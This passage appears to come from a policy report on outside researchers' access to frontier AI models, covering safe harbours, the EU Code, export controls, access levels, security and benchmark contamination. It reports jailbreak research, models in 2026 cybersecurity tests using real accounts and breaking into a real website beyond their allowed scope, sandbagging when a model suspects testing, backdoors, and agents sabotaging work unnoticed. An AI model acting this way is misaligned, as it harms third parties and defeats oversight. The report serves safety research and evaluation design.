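The refusal was partly good news for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three common techniques that, in the Office's view, don't by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing limits on how fast a user can send requests. All three may still break a company's terms. Decrypting a protected file for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

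In the round now under way, the first comments on new exemptions are due by 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office also plans to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, which would keep the security research exemption in force until October 2030. Even with a new exemption for AI research, a company could still close a researcher's account.

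### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

Companies can fix much of the trouble themselves because contracts cause much of it. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises, a legal safe harbour and a technical one.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone whose good-faith research followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, restore any it suspended by mistake and offer a transparent appeal.

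Researchers would also have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details of any flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The proposal's most important condition concerns who judges good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but both reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher qualified. That gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection to depend on what researchers did, which they could later defend in court, rather than who they were. With the request-a-copy button, by contrast, the author decides in advance.

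Attackers could claim to be researchers. The proposal deals with this well for lawsuits, because people who break the rules get no protection. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because the company has to decide within minutes whether to block someone who may be planning a real attack. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse. They admit that companies could undermine this by choosing only a few partners and leaving out their critics.

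### Which developers have adopted such terms

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. In its policy on Bugcrowd, another bug-reporting platform, OpenAI promises protection for research on "model issues" that follows the policy.

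OpenAI's later programmes are harder to interpret. The *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays for reports of certain flaws, excludes jailbreaks, though the company sometimes runs private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological ones. A separate policy on technical vulnerabilities also excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to other channels. The safe harbour may still cover a flaw that earns no reward, but a researcher has to compare several documents to find out.

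A year after the proposal, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to refrain from legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms and support researchers if others sue.

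HackerOne's new safe-harbor terms cover only systems that the adopter owns or controls. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model could authorise tests of the chatbot, but not of the model. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among the platform's customers but doesn't name any company that has adopted the new terms. HackerOne's older *Safe Harbor*, for security research, directs both sides to common best practice if they disagree about good faith. That is fairer than letting the company decide, but it doesn't appoint anyone independent to settle the disagreement.

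Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A study of how often a model flatters its users might not fit that definition, because flattery is a fault but not really a vulnerability. The policy supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing.

These promises all protect people who can already use a model, but none requires a company to hand over a helpful-only version, a checkpoint or a transcript. A researcher with complete immunity from lawsuits could still have only the public product to study. Conversely, a company may give a tester unusually deep access under a contract that lets the company end it at any time.

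### What the EU Code promises outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice (2025) combines access with legal protection, at least for some evaluators. Once a model is on the market, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access includes the versions' chains of thought, where these exist. The companies must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications and may not train on an evaluator's prompts or results without permission.

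The Code forbids "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the findings, which covers account bans as well as lawsuits. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), compared with the 90 days common in security research.

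A separate commitment covers formal assessments of serious risks, including those done before release. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model has already been shown to be as safe as a comparable one, or reasonable efforts to find such evaluators have failed. Evaluators may need access to activations and gradients as well as the model's answers, and they must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

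The Code leaves important terms open. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes". They suggest these correspond roughly to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but their interpretation doesn't bind the EU's AI Office. The company also writes the selection criteria and picks the evaluators. Someone who tests a model from an ordinary account without being selected can't safely rely on the ban on retaliation.

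OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can show that it does in another way.

The European Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. It can request information, and it can now also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A rejected applicant can complain to the AI Office but can't use the Code to force a company to give access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is stronger here because a regulator decides on the researcher's application.

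### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Anyone who gets deeper access will almost certainly have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Companies have a legal reason to insist on one. In the United States, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has value because others don't know it. A developer that shared details of its training methods without conditions could lose the right to stop anyone from using them.

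Trade-secret law can restrict a researcher more than copyright does. Copyright protects the wording of a transcript, so researchers can usually describe what the model did in their own words. A trade secret can consist of the facts themselves, so paraphrasing them doesn't avoid the restriction. Trade-secret law also has no general research exception like fair dealing in copyright.

How a researcher learned something also matters. US and EU law generally allow people to work out a secret by examining a lawfully obtained product, although a contract may forbid it. Suppose a researcher infers a model's approximate size from its public behaviour, then joins an assessment at the company and sees the exact figure. Publishing the original estimate is now risky, because the company may suspect it came from the confidential documents. The researcher should keep a dated record of the earlier work,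 and the confidentiality agreement should exclude anything the researcher already knew or later learns independently.

Charnock and colleagues warn that organisations that evaluate several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Assigning different staff to each developer would reduce the risk, but a small non-profit may have only two or three people who can do the work.

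A harder case is an evaluator who finds a serious danger that the company wants to keep quiet. US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't protect people who post the secret online. It also may not cover a danger that involves no violation, which could be common in a field with few specific rules. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but outside evaluators aren't employees.

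The agreement should therefore say what evaluators can always disclose. At a minimum, it should let them disclose what they asked for, what they received and whether the company removed anything from their report, and let them contact a named regulator. A company could accept these terms without revealing how its model works. Evaluators will be in a much weaker position if they have to negotiate these rights after they find a problem.

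### Sending models abroad and sharing them with foreign researchers

Export controls can override an agreement between a developer and a researcher. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so sharing it with a Canadian postdoc in Boston may count as exporting it to Canada.

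The US government does not currently enforce a general licence requirement for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and the Trump administration's policy is not to enforce it. The controls generally do not cover weights that a developer has already posted for anyone to download.

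A developer can therefore usually send its own weights to a researcher in France, for example, without a licence. The exceptions include sanctioned countries and people, and military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. It has regularly sent these letters to firms that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them.

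On 12 June 2026 Commerce used such a letter against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

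The letter was reportedly sent after another US company warned that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing their full hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Either way, developers have a new reason to be nervous about outside testing, since a researcher's discovery can now lead to a product's withdrawal.

On 26 June Commerce removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export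 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown believes this is the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote use of the model as an export, although BIS had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not have had that power in June. The government had some grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported capabilities, but it cited rules about particular countries to justify a worldwide restriction.

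An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because Commerce has withdrawn the controls, the courts may never decide whether it had the authority to impose them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to.

The main lesson for an access scheme is that a developer's approval may not last. Even if Anthropic had approved every foreign academic who applied, it would have had to cut them all off in June. The government also decided who could regain access first, and a university studying deception in AI models would have had no obvious place on a list of infrastructure operators.

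A small research programme could cope with a government order restricting access better than a mass-market product could. Its access desk would already know who its users were, so it could keep access open for those the order didn't affect. The others would need an agreement that pauses their project instead of cancelling it, preserves their work on the company's systems and restores the lost time. The company should also record that the government stopped the work, because otherwise it would look as if the company had refused access.

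### Bills to put government evaluators inside companies

Congress is also considering proposals that would require developers to admit evaluators they hadn't invited. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would station government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

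Two other proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

Government evaluators with a statutory right of access wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill, which is an advantage over the voluntary arrangements at OpenAI and elsewhere. But they would investigate the government's questions. An academic with a different question wouldn't benefit unless the final law let the evaluators bring in outside specialists or share their findings. That academic would also need separate protection from account bans and lawsuits.

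### Legal obstacles and remedies

In the table below, the remedies are suggestions, except where a safe harbour or the EU Code already provides them.

| Item | Who is exposed, and to what | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, used through an ordinary account | Researcher: account ban, contract claim, possible computer-misuse claim | Safe harbour for all good-faith safety research, with an independent appeal |
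| Helpful-only version | Researcher: prosecution if the outputs are illegal to create | Written authorisation that lists permitted tests; official guidance or a change in the law for illegal content |
| Activations and gradients | Researcher: trade-secret claim after publication | Agreement that defines the secrets and excludes earlier or independent knowledge |
| Weights | Developer: loss of trade secrets, penalties for an unlicensed export | Work on the developer's systems; checks on recipient and destination before any transfer |
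| Transcripts | Researcher: breach of confidentiality | Fixed review period, limited grounds for redaction and a permitted route to a regulator |
| Another organisation's benchmark questions | Holder: copyright or contract claim by the owner | Permission to show samples, agreed when the holder buys the questions |
| Any restricted model, used by a foreign researcher | Developer: sudden licence requirement; researcher: loss of access | Verified users, and terms that pause the project and restore lost time |

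## Giving access to a model without losing control of it

A developer may have all the legal permission it needs and still be unsure what to hand over. With the request-a-copy button, the author sends the file. This is nearly harmless for a paper, because a reader who shares the copy with a colleague is spreading a text that the journal's subscribers can already read. Sending out a model's weights could be just as easy, but the consequences could be much worse.

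### Why weights are riskier to send than papers

As Shevlane warned, a developer can't take weights back if they later prove harmful. Recipients can also change the model, which may make it more dangerous than the original, whereas changing a paper only produces a bad copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives the example of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023. Its creator started from an open-source model, GPT-J 6B, and claimed to have retrained it on data about malware. The report also cites an experiment that used retraining to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

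Finally, people can use a model for purposes the requester never mentioned. A linguist who requests a thesis to check its methodology can't do much else with it, but a researcher who receives a model's weights to study how it stores facts can also use them to write software and persuasive emails, as can anyone who steals the file. So even if the requester fills in the form honestly, whoever reviews it learns little about what might happen to the copy.

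### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried something close to the request-a-copy button in February 2023, when it sent the weights of its new LLaMA model to researchers it had approved. Someone then posted the complete model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Their account relies on a letter that two US senators sent to Meta's chief executive that June, so it reflects the view of the company's critics. But the basic facts still show the weakness of the method, because choosing the recipients didn't help once the file was public, and Meta's takedown notices didn't stop the copies from spreading.

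Companies have since published the weights of many models on purpose. Meta did so with LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that usually publishes its weights, released its V4 model in April 2026 and estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models.

Openly released models have made many access requests unnecessary. A researcher who wants to know how models in general represent false statements can download one and study its internals without anyone's permission. Open releases have also reduced the harm that leaking an older model could do, since criminals may already have something as good. But they don't help answer questions about a particular closed model, such as whether its training taught it to deceive, and a leak would matter most for the newest models,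 which open releases have yet to match.

### How small risks add up

If each approved recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that none of 50 recipients leaks them is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 39%. For *n* recipients who each have an independent chance *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

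| Chance that each recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 50 recipients | 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The 1% is only illustrative, because nobody has good data on how often approved researchers leak weights. The table shows how much the overall risk depends on this rate. Very careful recipients could keep the risk fairly low even in a large programme, but if each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, a leak becomes more likely than not at 69 recipients.

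Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the file. If 49 of them each have a 0.1% chance and one careless laboratory has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%, almost all of it from that laboratory. The risk also grows over time, because a recipient who keeps the file can leak it years later. If the 1% were an annual risk, 50 recipients would have about a 92% chance of at least one leak within five years.

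Assuming that recipients leak independently makes the figures somewhat too high. If they all used the same faulty file-transfer program, their leaks would tend to happen together, so more years would pass with no leak. This gives the developer little reassurance, because one leak is enough to lose control of the model.

If someone steals a researcher's password for a model on the developer's servers, the developer can cancel the password and end the thief's access. For this reason, nearly every serious proposal keeps the weights with the developer and varies what outsiders can do with them.

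### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026. Each combines a kind of access to the model with an amount of information about it.

| Level | What the tester gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with little serious risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in ability |
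| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

How long testers have access is a separate matter from how deep that access is. External testers have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 business days, and two organisations had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester with deep access for four days may learn less than one with shallow access for a month, because four days leaves no time to fix a faulty test and rerun it.

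The levels give companies and testers a common vocabulary, but papers draw the boundaries between them differently. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the same three levels, allow some retraining at AL2. Hurel and colleagues also reserve the model's unedited reasoning for AL2, though Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that black-box testers sometimes have it. A researcher who asks for "AL2 access" could therefore get something unexpected, and would do better to list the functions they need.

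Research needs also don't fit neatly into levels of access. Bucknall and Trager, who reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers in 2023, found that the access required varies greatly between fields. Someone who studies a model's training may need a lot of information but hardly need to use the model.

### Ordinary API use

An API lets a researcher send a model thousands of prompts and analyse the answers. Bucknall and Trager found that this access was enough for many evaluations at the time, although the researchers they interviewed expected to need more in future. API access suits questions about what users experience, such as whether a chatbot gives men and women different medical advice.

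Ordinary access hides why the model gave an answer. It can also hide what the model is able to do, because the safeguards block some requests. Limits on how fast a customer can send prompts may leave a researcher with too few answers for reliable statistics. The company may also replace the model halfway through a study, a problem that a reader with a copy of a paper never has. Not having a permanent copy is therefore a disadvantage for the researcher. Bucknall and Trager recommend keeping old versions available after newer ones come out and telling researchers which version they are using.

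They also want researchers to see the probabilities behind a model's choice of words. Suppose a model responds to a certain prompt with a particular dangerous sentence once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who sends the prompt 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that sentence. If the API can report the probability of a chosen piece of text, the researcher can look it up instead. But some developers withhold these probabilities to protect trade secrets.

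Ordinary access is the cheapest kind for the developer because the service already exists. However, a competitor could use the model's answers to train its own, a practice called "distillation". OpenAI suggested in 2025 that DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues rate the danger of theft through ordinary queries as medium. A developer can reduce it by watching for unusual patterns of use, but may ban some users by mistake.

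### Versions with fewer safeguards

A helpful-only model gives testers a better idea of the worst someone could do with it. If the model can't design a working cyberattack even when it doesn't refuse, refusals matter less. If it can, the company knows how much depends on the safeguards.

A high score on a dangerous task with this version shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them. To find that out, a tester needs the model with its safeguards in place, and preferably some knowledge of how they work. OpenAI called for this kind of "grey box" testing in principles it published in September 2026, according to Constantin.

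Developers are cautious about supplying models with limited safety training. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes such versions only as potentially helpful. The Forum expects testers to provide adequate security guarantees first. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that developers had reason to worry, though the models themselves caused the trouble, not dishonest testers.

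### The testing incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of external cybersecurity tests. Both tests used reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The first happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had set up simulated networks for the models to attack and deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI told the models which networks were in bounds, but not which uses of the open internet were allowed. Some models then used real accounts and services outside the test. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. It noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

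The second happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular meant to isolate its test from the internet, but a configuration mistake left it connected. The test's fictional target happened to share a name with a real website, and the model broke into that website. Irregular paused the evaluations and notified those affected.

OpenAI had kept the weights, as structured access requires, and neither problem came from a stolen copy. But the testers' systems determined what the model could reach, so an access agreement has to cover the systems around the model as well as the people who use it.

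In response, OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how it identifies high-risk tests and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop a test, and clarify how testers should report incidents. OpenAI promised to work with other developers, testers and national institutes on shared practices.

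These were plans for a review, not finished rules. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company contains and monitors models from research to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, and has restricted internet access. But OpenAI took these steps after the separate break-in at Hugging Face, so they don't show what the August review changed for outside testers.

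Some changes seem worthwhile whatever the review found. The developer and tester could agree in writing on what the model may contact, then check before the test that it can't contact anything else. Someone with authority to stop the test should also watch it run. These changes will make tests slower and more expensive, and may leave some small organisations unable to run the most dangerous ones on their own computers.

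### Visible reasoning

A model can get the same low score on a biology test because it didn't know the answers, because it decided not to help, or because it suspected it was being tested and underperformed on purpose. Its chain of thought may show testers which of these happened.

Companies have started to share unedited model reasoning with outside testers. METR received it from every participating company for its report on early 2026. Summaries would have been less useful because they might have left out the odd remark that a tester is looking for.

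Even unedited reasoning can be incomplete, since a model may be influenced by something it never writes down. An incriminating passage is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding only harmless passages is much weaker evidence that no problem exists. The main risk to the developer in sharing the reasoning is that competitors could use it to train their own models, but this risk is small if it goes only to a few testers who have agreed to keep it confidential.

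### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Bucknall and Trager distinguish several ways to do this. In the simplest, the researcher supplies examples of good answers. The researcher can also supply a custom formula that scores the model's errors, for instance to penalise a particular habit, or reward the model for results it achieves by trial and error. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer at least the simplest method to sufficiently trusted researchers with relevant projects.

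This allows research that can't be done with prompts alone. A researcher can test whether a small amount of extra training removes a model's safeguards, which matters if the company sells fine-tuning to customers. Extra training can also bring out an ability the model has but doesn't show.

A model that passes a chemistry test after training on chemistry may have had the skill all along or may have just learned it. One check is to give a weaker model the same training and see whether it improves as much. Researchers also need to know what the company's fine-tuning service does with their data, and Bucknall and Trager ask companies to be more open about this.

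Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. An intruder could remove safety controls or insert a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a secret signal triggers. Part of this danger disappears if the researcher works on a separate copy that the developer hosts and later deletes, because changes to that copy can't affect customers. The altered copy could still help its user do harm, so the developer would have to restrict who can use it and what it can connect to.

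### Inspecting the internals through an interface

A researcher can learn more by looking at a model's activations, the values it computes as it works. Suppose one pattern of activations appears whenever a model writes that it is being tested. The researcher could search for the same pattern in conversations where the model doesn't mention a test, then suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the pattern probably affects the behaviour and isn't just a by-product of it.

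Bucknall and Trager found that such work is among the most demanding because it often requires both viewing and changing the model's internals. A special interface can allow both without releasing the weights.

The developer would need to limit how much raw data leaves its servers. Someone who records enough of the values that enter and leave one of a model's simpler steps can calculate that step's weights by solving simultaneous equations. For many studies, the interface could return a summary or a graph instead of the raw values.

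The main drawback for researchers is that they can do only what the interface supports, and investigating an unexpected result may require an operation that nobody built. They also have to trust that the interface is connected to the right model. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might eventually confirm this. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where several parties can combine data without showing it to each other. But Charnock and colleagues warn that these tools need to become more efficient for very large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

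### Working on site

Some questions concern the company as much as the model. A researcher studying whether the company would notice an AI agent sabotaging the company's work has to examine the monitoring system and the records of what it flagged. Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of a problem that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers give independent evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It argues that working inside the company can allow deeper study under stronger security controls. This is plausible because the company can supply the computers and keep the data in the building. GovAI wants these assessments to be continuous and to begin with how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents, and with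 the alignment of its models.

OpenAI's pilot is narrower. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

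On-site researchers still miss things. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Internal messages contain a lot of private and irrelevant material, so there is a case for withholding most of them. The limits on talking to staff are harder to defend, because a researcher may not know whom to ask for.

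For on-site work, the company needs staff to supervise visitors and explain its systems, and the visitors have to give up other projects for weeks or months. A company could serve thousands of researchers with an API but probably only a few dozen on site.

### Securing outsiders' access

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, developers and security specialists, about the dangers of outside testing. They asked how each kind of access could contribute to theft of the model, theft of the methods behind it, tampering, the bypassing of safeguards and accidental exposure. They added that stolen credentials and accounts that stay active after a project ends are problems for every kind of access.

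The paper's ratings are indicative expert judgments, and some of the threats remain hypothetical. Google supported the project, and the authors say the views are their own. Most of the paper's real cases come from outside AI testing, but some are relevant to it. In August 2025, thieves stole the digital keys of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, then used them to copy large amounts of data. A trusted outside tester could be an equally attractive target.

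Several of the remedies are routine in other industries. The developer can require testers to log in with a physical security key, give each tester only the functions the project needs, and set accounts to expire automatically. It can also provide a workspace that blocks file exports. Testers can train their staff, report breaches quickly and delete data when they finish. For on-site visits, Charnock and colleagues mention escorts, background checks and special rooms for reading documents.

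Logging has a drawback that gets little attention in these proposals. If the developer records every prompt, it can see which fault a critical researcher is looking for and may fix it before anyone measures it. The fix would help users but hinder research into how common such faults were. The developer's security staff could withhold the logs from the team that trains the model unless they found signs of misuse.

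The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessors to demonstrate their security before they get privileged access, and to receive only the minimum information necessary. It singles out weights and training data for protection. Restricting access to weights is sensible, since hardly any of the research described above requires testers to take them away. Limiting information to the minimum is more doubtful as a general rule if the developer decides what is necessary. The Forum itself says that repeating a company's test may require a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, so the minimum can be substantial.

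Strict security requirements could also exclude universities. A small laboratory may be unable to protect a helpful-only model on its own computers but able to use one in a workspace that the developer runs. A developer that demands high security should therefore offer such a workspace instead of rejecting applicants who lack a secure one of their own.

### Choosing the least access that can answer the question

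Too much access creates needless danger, but too little can produce false reassurance, because a company could truthfully announce that independent testers found no problem when they had no means of finding one. The amount of access should therefore depend on what it would mean if the testers found nothing.

A researcher can start with a public model and move through the access options one at a time, asking at each step what else could explain a null result. If the current level of access can't rule out an important alternative explanation, the researcher requests the extra function that could. The researcher can stop once both a positive and a negative result would be informative.

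Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the imaginary Model 2026-14 behaves better when it notices that it is being tested. The researcher can't find this out from a public model, because it was trained differently. With API access to Model 2026-14, the researcher could compare its behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic situations. If it behaved the same in both, it might have recognised both as tests, so the researcher would need to see its reasoning. If the reasoning never mentioned tests, the model might still have recognised them, and only then would there be a good case for inspecting its activations. The researcher would never need the weights, the training data or access to the company's office.

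The same approach gives different answers to other questions.

| Question | Least access likely to answer it | Why less wouldn't be enough |
|---|---|---|
| How do models in general represent false statements? | A public open-weight model | An API doesn't show internal values |
| Does a chatbot advise men and women differently? | Ordinary API, with a fixed version | Another company's model may behave differently |
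| Could a model help with a cyberattack if its safeguards failed? | Helpful-only version in an isolated workspace | Refusals would hide its ability |
| Can customers remove the safeguards by retraining a model? | Fine-tuning of a copy on the developer's servers | Prompts leave the weights unchanged |
| Would the company notice an agent sabotaging its work? | On-site access to monitors and their records | The model alone doesn't reveal how the company supervises it |

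It is better to approve particular functions than to move a researcher up a level, which could add dangerous access that the project doesn't need. For example, a researcher who studies the company's monitors may need to visit its offices but have no use for activations.

The approach works less well for exploratory research, where nobody knows in advance which explanation will matter. A researcher who notices something strange in a model's activations may need to retrain the model the following week. The developer could approve a small set of functions at first and agree on a quick procedure for adding others. For each addition, the researcher would explain which result made it necessary.

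## Giving access to evaluation data

A developer can let researchers use a model without giving them the weights, but researchers usually have to read evaluation data to learn anything from it. Cancelling their access afterwards doesn't remove their knowledge of the test questions. Request-a-copy services offer little experience with sharing data, although repositories hold datasets as well as papers. The University of Cambridge's *Who is requesting what through Cambridge's Request a Copy service* (2017) reports that 97% of the first 3,240 requests were for articles and theses.

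Different kinds of evaluation data carry different risks, so a holder that treats them as one package will probably withhold everything because of the most sensitive part.

| Item | Usual holder | Main reasons to withhold it | Can the holder safely send one copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Whoever wrote the test, and sometimes a developer that paid for it | Contamination; dangerous content in tests on biology or cyberattacks | Often a sample, to a named person who agrees not to pass it on; seldom the whole test |
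| Scoring code | Whoever wrote or runs the test | It may contain the answers or reveal how to cheat | Yes, if it works without the answers; otherwise the holder can run it for the researcher |
| Transcripts | Whoever ran the test, and often the developer | They repeat the questions, and may contain hazardous details, personal data or trade secrets | Often, after redaction |
| Aggregate results | The developer or evaluator | Commercial secrecy, especially before a launch | Nearly always |

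### How answers reach a model

Contamination usually means that test items have entered a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any way a model gets the answer without the ability the test is meant to measure, and describes five such ways.

Suppose a laboratory writes a private test in which a model must name the gene behind a patient's illness. Someone might post the questions online, where a developer's software could collect them for training. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level, even though the questions had been reworded.

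The model might also have trained on the published case report that the laboratory used to write a question, and could then recall the answer without having seen the question. If the test asks the model to predict a discovery that scientists made before the developer collected the training data, the model only has to remember it. A model may also have practised so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern and skips the reasoning. Finally, an agent with internet access or other tools may find the answer during the test.

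Keeping a test private also prevents an agent from looking it up, so Angulo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that privacy closes only the first of these routes. But an agent can still find public source material that helps it solve the test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a model that solved an unpublished mathematics problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the test, since finding the right paper is also a research skill.

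Contamination is hard to detect afterwards. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports on a published method that looked for signs of test items in a model's activations. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the method scored 54 when an item had appeared once in training and 52 when it had appeared twice.

### What each safeguard prevents

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), which assesses medical benchmarks, gives credit for practical precautions such as encryption, controlled distribution and canary strings, and doesn't require an impossible guarantee. A canary string is unique text that a test's author puts in the files as a marker. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can check whether a finished model can reproduce the string.

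| Safeguard | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download, where users register and accept terms | Keeps out the automated programs that collect web pages for training | A registered user reposts the test |
| Canary string | Helps developers filter out the test and helps others detect training on it | Someone copies the questions without the string, or the developer doesn't search for it |
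| Encryption | Stops crawlers and search tools from reading the files | Someone posts a decrypted copy |
| Private test set | Keeps the questions from nearly everyone | The source material is public, or the questions leak while someone is running the test |
| Rotation, where new questions replace old ones | Limits how long a leak matters | New questions follow a familiar pattern, and scores from different versions are hard to compare |

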